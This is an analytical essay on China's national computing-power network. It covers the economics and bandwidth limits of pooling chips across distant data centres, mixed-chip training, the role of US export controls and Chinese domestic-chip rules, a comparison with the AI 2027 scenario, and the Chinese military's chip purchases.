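Suppose a data centre in Shanghai has 100 free chips and one in Gansu has 600. A company that needs 500 chips for a week cannot get them in Shanghai. A scheduler could check the register, reserve 500 chips in Gansu, copy the data and software there, start the job and send back the result. The two sites don't have to work on the same calculation, so this kind of pooling mainly requires a good booking system and compatible software.

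Copying a 750-gigabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes about 1.7 hours, and copying 100 terabytes of training data takes more than nine days. Renting such a line between east and west cost about 160,000 yuan (roughly $24,000) a month, according to the Beijing association, and could account for 75% of a task's total cost. At the assumed difference in electricity prices, a year's savings from about 900 H200s would pay a year's rent on one line. Part of the cost comes from indirect routes. Data from Qingyang, for example, travelled west to Lanzhou and then south-east to Xi'an before continuing to the coast.

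The association also found that some tasks could not run at the western sites because data centres used different operating systems and customers sent programs written for GPUs to sites that had only ordinary processors. Schedulers can avoid sending programs to unsuitable sites if the register describes each site accurately, but a program written for Nvidia's CUDA still needs changes before it can run on Huawei's chips.

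Inference suits this arrangement. The operator copies the model to a site once, and each request and answer then usually takes only a few kilobytes. Most users would not notice an extra 20 milliseconds, which is about as long as an H20 needs to produce one fragment of text in the earlier example. Adapting an existing model to a company's documents also works well, because the job is small enough for one site.

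China uses one official time zone, and demand in most regions rises and falls at similar hours, so moving requests between provinces evens out the daily peak less than it would in a country where evening comes hours later in the west. Operators can gain more by running training or research jobs on inference chips at night, but they don't need a national network to do that within their own data centres.

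Large training runs can use the west too, provided the whole run fits into one site. In 央视新闻's *国常会最新部署算力网建设 企业将迎来哪些机遇？* (2026), the economist Zhu Keli proposes placing long training runs at the western hubs and inference that needs quick answers in eastern cities. This would avoid splitting a single training run across sites, which is the most difficult form of pooling.

### Joining distant sites for one training run

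Neither site in the example can supply 650 chips alone, so a company that needs that many has to split one calculation between them. In the simplest method, each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data. Each site then calculates a gradient, a set of numbers that shows how to adjust each of the model's parameters. The sites exchange and average their gradients, update their copies of the model and begin the next step.

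For a model with 100 billion parameters and two bytes for each number, a full set of gradients takes up

100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 gigabytes = 1,600 gigabits.

On a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, the exchange takes

1,600 ÷ 100 = 16 seconds,

and the sites have to repeat it at every step. This assumes that each site first combines the gradients from its own chips and that the link runs at full speed in both directions.

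Whether 16 seconds is a long time depends on how long the chips calculate between exchanges. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. A step that processes four million fragments therefore needs 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. If H100s reach 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the results are:

| | 1,000 H100s in total | 10,000 H100s in total |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per step | 6 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
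| Exchange at 100 gigabits a second | 16 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Share of time spent calculating, if the chips wait | 27% | 4% |

Two sites with 500 chips each would together do as much work as about 270 chips in one place, so either site could do better alone. Larger clusters make the problem worse, because their chips finish the arithmetic sooner but still have to wait for the same exchange of data between sites.

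The limit here is bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries each second. The 20-millisecond delay that officials emphasise adds almost nothing to the 16 seconds. Chinese planners also want to use hollow-core fibre, in which light travels through air instead of glass and arrives about a third sooner. That would help services that need quick responses, but a shorter delay alone would not let a link carry more gradients each second.

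Mixture-of-experts models, which many Chinese developers prefer, are even harder to split this way. For DeepSeek's V3, a full exchange would take about 107 seconds on the same link. Because the model uses only about an eighteenth of its parameters for each token, 1,000 H100s would do the arithmetic for four million tokens in little more than two seconds. Larger batches would improve the ratio of computing time to exchange time, but beyond a certain size, more examples per step no longer help the model learn.

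### Ways to reduce the traffic

Developers can send data while the chips are still calculating. About two-thirds of the arithmetic in a step goes into working out gradients, and a site can send the finished ones while it computes the rest. If the exchange finishes within that time, the chips barely have to wait. In the example, this would require about 400 gigabits a second for 1,000 H100s and 4,000 gigabits a second for 10,000. Fibre-optic cables can carry that much, but someone has to reserve the capacity for one customer. Google trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres in 2023, using its own network and its own uniform chips.

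Sites can also exchange results less often, each training its own copy of the model for many steps and then sharing only the accumulated change. With 1,000 H100s and a 16-second exchange, the chips would spend 98% of the time calculating if the sites communicated once every 130 steps. With 10,000 H100s, reaching the same share would require about 1,300 steps between exchanges. The copies diverge between exchanges, so developers have to check that the combined model learns as well as one trained in a single place.

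In January 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published an improved version of this approach, Streaming DiLoCo. It synchronises one part of the model at a time, continues training during the exchange and sends data at lower numerical precision. In their experiments it reduced the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold with similar model quality. However, they tested it on models with billions of parameters, far smaller than the largest Chinese ones. Later that year Epoch AI outlined how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about two dozen sites. This would require a purpose-built network thousands of kilometres long, so the plan is suited to building new data centres where power is available and is of little use for combining leftover chips.

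The Future Network Test Facility, an experimental network that connects 40 cities, opened in December 2025. Its backers said that computing centres joined through it could reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Liu Yunjie, the engineer who leads the project, said that training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes more than 500,000 steps. According to Liu, each step took about 16 seconds on the new network and would take over 20 seconds longer without it.

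These figures are plausible for a small cluster. At 98% efficiency, the chips would lose only about 0.3 seconds of each 16-second step. Sending 200 gigabytes in that time would need 5,000 gigabits a second, but about 150 would be enough if the exchange took place while the chips were computing. With the model and batch in the example, around 380 H100s could complete a step in 16 seconds. A cluster of 10,000 would need over 25 times as much bandwidth to be equally efficient. It would also be easier to reach 98% if the sites exchanged results only occasionally, but the model might then learn more slowly, which the efficiency figure would not reflect.

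Outsiders cannot judge the 98% figure without knowing the number and type of chips, the size of the model, the speed of the links and how often the sites communicated. The best test would be to train the same model twice, once at a single site and once across the network, and compare how long each run took to reach the same quality. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the figure shows that long-distance training can work under favourable conditions, but not that a developer could get similar results by joining spare capacity at ordinary data centres.

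### Combining different chips

Spare capacity in China is also likely to be a mix of chip types, which slows training even within one building. Every chip has to finish its share of each step before the next can start, so fast chips sit idle until the slow ones finish.

Developers can reduce the waiting by giving the faster chips more of the model's layers. Suppose a model with 80 layers, which process text in sequence, is split between equal numbers of Huawei Ascend 910Bs and Nvidia H20s. The 910B is about 2.5 times as fast as the H20 at 16-bit arithmetic. If each group gets 40 layers, the 910Bs have to wait for the H20s, and together they achieve only 56% of their combined speed. With 57 layers on the 910Bs and 23 on the H20s, they reach 98%.

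In practice, chips from different makers need software that lets them exchange data directly, but Nvidia and Huawei each have their own. The chips must also produce results similar enough to keep training stable, and their memory limits how many layers each can hold. In May 2025, a Chinese research team presented H2, a system that addresses several of these problems. It automatically divides the layers among the chips according to speed, memory and communication. A mixed cluster of 1,024 chips of several makes trained a 100-billion-parameter model up to 16% faster than the team's results for uniform clusters would predict. One likely reason is that chips with more memory can handle the parts of the model that need it most.

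The H2 result suggests that mixing chips need not waste much speed when engineers can tune the whole system. That setup is very different from a marketplace where customers rent whichever chips are available. The best way to divide a model's layers depends on the exact chips, so the model would have to be divided again whenever the available chips changed. A failure at one site could also stop work at all the others.

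### Which shortages pooling can relieve

Pooling can help most with shortages that arise because chips are in the wrong place or belong to the wrong company. A start-up that needs 200 chips for a month, a university running experiments or a service with a sudden rush of users can use spare chips at another site without linking them to chips elsewhere. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax, which would otherwise have to rent from large competitors, could benefit from a market with many sellers. But the network would have to give them access on fair terms, and Gao expects scheduling to begin within companies and among selected partners.

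The total gain would probably be modest. If better scheduling kept an additional 10% of the monitored capacity busy, it would add the equivalent of about 150,000 H100s in continuous use. That would cover a large part of the 237,000 that ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino estimated Chinese companies need to answer all requests. But it is only about a seventh of what Chinese companies rent abroad by ChinaTalk's count, and much of it would be slower chips with weaker links. The gain would also come only once, whereas new chips add to the supply every year.

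Developers who need thousands of fast, closely connected chips for several months would get much less from the network. Tencent is one example, since it seems to be short of chips for training rather than for its services. Such a company would get more from one site with 60,000 chips, like Zhengzhou, than from the same number spread over a hundred data centres. Building more sites of that size requires chips and high-bandwidth memory, which a scheduler cannot supply.

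## Whether the controls drive China's state programmes

Many accounts present China's national computing network as a response to the American chip controls. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, from the German research institute MERICS, says the authorities are building the network "partly in response" to the controls. But a country might also pool its computers because it has built too many in the wrong places. If the controls motivated the network, China should have started or changed it after October 2022, officials should mention foreign restrictions when they explain it, and engineers should have designed it for the mix of chips that the controls left China with.

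### Before October 2022

The controls cannot have started East Data West Compute, though they may have changed how China carried it out. China launched the programme in February 2022, almost eight months before the controls, and MERICS itself dates it to 2021. The ideas behind it are older. Hanso notes that the 2016 five-year plan already included national data centres and that the 2017 AI plan added supercomputing centres for AI. In May 2021 the NDRC named large-scale scheduling of computing power as one of the project's aims, so Chinese planners wanted to pool computing power, and not just build data centres, well before the United States restricted AI chips.

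They were not the first American restrictions, however. The United States restricted Huawei in 2019 and cut it off from foreign foundries in 2020, the year in which East Data West Compute first appeared in an NDRC document. Chinese planners therefore had reason to expect further restrictions. But in 2021 Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips, so there was no national shortage of AI chips for a network to relieve.

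The official reasons at the launch concerned land and energy. In an interview published by China's State Council, the NDRC official Sun Wei said that most data centres were in the east, where shortages of both threatened their growth, while the west had plenty of renewable electricity. The project was also meant to narrow the gap between the regions. Governments do not always publish their motives, but these reasons fit the project's geography, whereas a chip shortage would not explain building in Gansu instead of Shanghai.

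### What officials said later

After October 2022, Chinese writing about computing mentioned foreign restrictions more often. In the state press, for example, Global Times published *China boosts R&D for computing power infrastructure amid US technology blockage* (2023). In a Chinese commentary from the same year, translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, the writer urged the country to concentrate its resources on a domestic chip supply chain because its leading technology companies were "repeatedly embargoed". *大模型时代我国高密度算力安全及发展研究* (Wang Zhihong, Gong Zhenwei and colleagues, 2026) lists supply-chain risk among five main challenges for China's AI computing and recommends a supply chain under Chinese control. Hanso thinks a 2025 Politburo study session on AI focused on independence in hardware and software as a direct response to American policy.

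These texts are mainly about making chips and other technology at home, not connecting data centres. Officials have usually given other reasons for the network itself. CSET's translation of the government's October 2023 *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* shows that, a year after the controls began, officials were stressing more capacity, better energy efficiency and lower carbon emissions. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, argued in a Communist Party journal that a unified system "would optimise resources, lower costs" and help with breakthroughs in advanced technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *China is spending billions on a national computing network*. His argument is partly about international competition, but it would also apply if China could buy any chip it wanted.

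The closest link between pooling and scarcity comes from Liu Yunjie, the engineer who leads the experimental network that connects 40 cities. *数算融合网络技术发展研究* (2025), by Liu, Wang and colleagues, recommends large-scale cooperation between computing centres to overcome the lack of computing power at single sites. The controls make that problem worse, because a site with weaker chips needs more of them to reach the same computing power. But Google has also trained a model across several data centres, without any shortage imposed by a foreign government.

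Pooling also has a domestic explanation. According to the consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2026), Beijing responded to the overbuilding of data centres by tightening approvals, setting minimum levels of use and exploring a state-run national cloud that would pool and allocate capacity. Idle capacity and a shortage of good chips can coexist, and pooling is a reasonable response to both. The idle capacity would have been a problem even without the controls.

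### A network for mixed chips

The network's design also supports the claim. One part of it, the China Computing Net, comes from Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei. According to MERICS, it combines different kinds of chips, which makes it useful to developers who have lost access to the best ones. A government plan for connecting computing centres, the *算力互联互通行动计划*, is also meant to link public computing power across different owners and chip architectures. Common standards are due by 2026 and most of the links by 2028.

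Without the controls, China would have had less need to connect different kinds of chips. Nvidia says it had about 95% of the Chinese market before them, so most AI data centres would probably have used its chips and software. The controls contributed to the mix of H20s, Ascends and older Nvidia chips that engineers now have to connect. But Peng Cheng Laboratory was helping Huawei train its PanGu models on Ascend chips in 2021, so the work on Chinese hardware had begun before the controls, although after the restrictions on Huawei.

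### Bans, subsidies and quotas

The controls had a clearer influence on the rules about whose chips Chinese data centres may use. But their timing does not suggest a simple reaction to American bans:

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | Restricts Huawei | Begins planning East Data West Compute |
| February 2022 | | Launches East Data West Compute |
| October 2022 | Restricts AI chips | |
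| August–September 2025 | Licenses the H20 | Discourages, then reportedly bans, purchases of certain Nvidia chips |
| November 2025 | | Reportedly bans foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres; press reports larger power subsidies for users of Chinese chips |
| January 2026 | Allows licences for the H200 | |
| June 2026 | | Reportedly drafts a plan with an 80% domestic share |

China adopted its strictest rules after the United States began selling it chips again. If Beijing had mainly wanted to relieve the shortage, it would have let the chips in. It seems to have cared more about protecting Chinese chipmakers and not depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. The controls probably strengthened the second concern by showing that the risk was real.

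Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, describes the ban, under which new data centres that had received any state money were to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. A private company in a north-western province had to suspend a state-funded project that was going to use Nvidia chips, before construction had begun.

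The ban could cover a large part of the industry. Reuters counted more than $100 billion in state funding for AI data centres since 2021, and most Chinese data centres have received some. But its sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide, and they did not name the authority that issued it. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the ban as in force. But the entry is based on the same press report and dates from the day it appeared, so it does not show how strictly officials have applied the ban since.

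The electricity subsidies followed from Beijing's own restrictions. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) summarises a *Financial Times* report that some of the largest data centres could cut their energy bills by up to half if they used Chinese chips. According to China Economic Review's summary of the same report, technology companies had complained to regulators that chips from Huawei and Cambricon cost more to run. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, which all have hubs in the national network, then offered larger subsidies.

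Huawei's CloudMatrix uses about twice as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's comparable Blackwell system, so halving the price of electricity makes the electricity cost per operation roughly equal. The discount alone does little to make Chinese chips attractive, because electricity costs so much less than the chips. It looks more like compensation for companies that Beijing had told not to buy Nvidia's products.

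The 80% domestic share in the draft plan of June 2026 covers AI chips as well as other core technology, according to Constantin. At current import levels the quota would hardly be a constraint. Huawei alone is expected to supply about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and Nvidia's legal sales from August to October came to at most about 90,000. Of these two amounts, Huawei's share is

880,000 ÷ (880,000 + 90,000) ≈ 91%.

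If China instead admitted the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, Huawei's share would fall to about 60%. The quota would then protect Huawei and its Chinese rivals, at least in the network's own data centres. This protection would matter most if both governments relaxed their restrictions, so the draft seems meant for a time when American chips are available again. Beijing has not publicly adopted it.

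### Would China have pursued self-reliance anyway?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a market they could not have won from Nvidia. He told the Associated Press that his Chinese competitors had become "giants". Before the controls, China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire, so a lot of demand had to go elsewhere. Chinese companies have rushed to become self-sufficient since the restrictions on Huawei in 2019, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

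When Chinese developers could no longer buy the best Nvidia chips, some had to get Huawei's chips to work instead, which gave Huawei users and revenue it had lacked. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, benefits from this argument, but the mechanism is plausible and consistent with Huawei's growing sales.

However, the Chinese state was already funding its semiconductor industry eight years before the AI chip controls. The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, cites an industry estimate that China has committed well over $150 billion to semiconductors for 2014 to 2030. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told the publication that keeping China dependent on Western technology indefinitely "isn't realistic", given decades of Chinese industrial policy. James Sanders of CNAS also expects China to develop its own AI chip industry eventually.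 He thinks the United States should decide whether to help China compete in AI in the meantime.

Beijing's behaviour since August 2025 supports Rasser and Sanders. It restricted both the H20 and the H200 after the United States offered them, whereas its push for self-reliance should have weakened if it were only a reaction to American bans. McGuire, writing in December 2025, thought Beijing had almost certainly refused the H20 as a tactic to obtain better chips. That explanation is now less convincing, because the United States then offered the much better H200 and Beijing still kept most of them out of the mainland. It might be holding out for Blackwells, but the domestic-chip rules suggest that it also wants to guarantee Huawei a market.

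Huang's supporters can reply that Beijing could refuse American chips only because the controls had already strengthened Huawei. If Nvidia had kept 95% of the market until 2025, a ban on its chips would have stopped most Chinese AI development. This is a good reply, but its explanation of Beijing's later policy depends on a judgement about what Huawei would have achieved without the controls, which nobody can observe.

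Spending data also do not show whether the controls drive the state programmes. The Cipher Brief reports that Chinese investment in chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53% in early 2025, although overall chip investment fell slightly. The controls could have caused this rise by making Chinese companies replace foreign machines or stockpile machines before the next restriction. But an industrial policy that had reached the stage of building factories would also raise spending on equipment. Comparing AI chips with simpler chips that the United States never restricted would be more informative. If Chinese companies had gained market share equally quickly in both, the controls would explain little of the growth.

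Even if the controls accelerated self-reliance, they may still have slowed China down overall, because a company can replace foreign parts while falling further behind in what it produces. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, reportedly told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. Rasser thinks this is possible for older chips and packaging but not for advanced AI processors. By McGuire's comparison, the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's at the end of 2025 and will be 17 times as powerful in the second half of 2027.

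Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues instead that Chinese laboratories adapt to the controls, though it accepts that the controls limit China's computing power. Its examples are DeepSeek's cheap models and Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 phone that surprised American officials. They show that Chinese companies can do more than some officials in Washington expected, but they are little evidence of whether the controls made the state spend more or plan differently.

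The controls may affect state programmes partly by changing how companies behave. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that tighter controls make Chinese companies depend more on government resources and so align more closely with the government's priorities. There is some support for this in MERICS's description of computing subsidies for smaller developers and of a partnership in Beijing through which the city expects capable companies to share their computing power. But when Moonshot needed better chips, it rented them abroad. The November 2026 rule will test the argument, because start-ups that lose such rentals will have to choose between commercial providers in China and whatever the state offers.

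The controls therefore probably had more influence on demand for Chinese chips than on the state's decision to support chipmaking. From 2022 to 2025, they brought customers to Huawei that it would otherwise have struggled to win. Since then, Beijing's own restrictions have accounted for much of this effect.

### The AI 2027 scenario and central allocation

A state that is short of chips could go further and decide who gets them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read forecast written as a story, describes China doing this. In the story, China's leader concludes in mid-2026 that the country is falling behind for lack of computing power and begins to nationalise AI research. The leading companies share their methods and chips in a group led by the fictional company DeepCent. The state builds a huge data centre for the group beside the Tianwan nuclear power station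 and sends most new chips there.

The forecast was fairly accurate about China's resources but has so far been wrong about what the state would do with them:

| | *AI 2027*, mid-2026 | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of the world's AI compute | About 12% | Nearly 10% in China, about 14% with rentals, at the end of 2025 |
| Gap behind the best American models | About six months | Three to seven months |
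| Chinese compute working for one project | Almost 50% | No known project of this kind |
| New chips sent to one site | Over 80% | Companies buy chips for their own data centres |

China is far from the scenario. The site in Zhengzhou has 60,000 Chinese chips, which belong to a network for many users. If they are Ascend 910Cs, they provide about 2% of the country's official total, and a project with half the roughly two million H100-equivalents in China would be more than 20 times as large. A million H200s would need 700 megawatts for the chips alone, more than twice the maximum at the Horinger data centre. Such a site would be hard to hide from satellites. The state could spread a secret project over several places, but training would be slower.

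Official policy is also evidence against the scenario. In June 2026 the NDRC's spokesperson, Li Chao, said that market forces would play the decisive role in the network and that the commission would coordinate and provide guidance, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). The plan for connecting computing centres similarly describes its approach as led by the market and promoted by the government. Chinese officials use such phrases routinely, so they are weak evidence by themselves. Companies' conduct is stronger evidence. In 2026 Tencent paid billions in advance for computing power, sellers tripled the price of servers, and start-ups looked for chips abroad. Developers would have had little reason to compete like this if the state had been assigning them chips.

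Some people in China want more central direction of computing power. Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a delegate to China's main political advisory body, complained in 2024 that companies had spread computing power over too many competing models. He called on the state to coordinate resources as it had for "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that produced China's first nuclear weapons and satellite. He was objecting to waste by Chinese companies, which the controls did not cause but do make more harmful.

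The state already rations H200s, since the NDRC has to approve each purchase. A national cloud like the one Rosa & Roubini describe could also let the government allocate capacity directly. So far, though, officials have mostly limited which foreign chips companies can buy. They have not publicly taken chips from one developer and given them to another, or decided which company should train the country's leading model. Either step would be a much clearer sign that scarcity was moving China towards the scenario in *AI 2027*.

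### Military buyers

Even without a central project, the Chinese state can make sure its most important users get chips first. This matters because the United States justifies the controls mainly on military grounds, and the Chinese military's known purchases are small. Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu searched the military's public purchase records from 2020, when these sales were still largely legal, and could identify only 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies (*Silicon Twist*, 2022).

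Such purchases continued after the controls. Reuters reviewed tender documents and reported in January 2024 that military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought small batches of banned Nvidia chips. One military unit in Wuxi had sought three A100s and later a single H100. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS found in purchases by universities and research institutes up to January 2026 fit the same pattern. Public records are good evidence that the controls have not stopped small orders, but the records surely omit secret contracts and cannot show how many chips the military has.

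Small orders from a priority buyer are difficult to stop because the state can fill them before others. Suppose the armed forces need 5,000 H100s and China has two million, so they need 0.25% of the supply. If the controls cut the supply by half, they would need 0.5%, and the state could still meet the whole demand by leaving commercial users with slightly less. Higher prices would not deter the armed forces much either. The 56 chips cost $1.7 million, so doubling the price would add $1.7 million, which is trivial for a national defence budget.

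A small number of chips is also enough for many military uses. If the 56 chips were all H100s, they could run two copies of a trillion-parameter model. A research institute could download such a model free from a Chinese developer and adapt it to its own data. Training one from scratch would take far more computing power. At peak speed, 56 H100s would need about 29 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

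The armed forces therefore depend on commercial companies for the best models, so the controls can affect them indirectly. If Alibaba or DeepSeek trains weaker models because it lacks chips, the military has weaker models to adapt. The controls could also affect the military more directly if it came to need hundreds of thousands of chips, for example to analyse surveillance data continuously. A few servers bought through a university would no longer be enough, and the military would compete with commercial services for a noticeable share of the chip supply.
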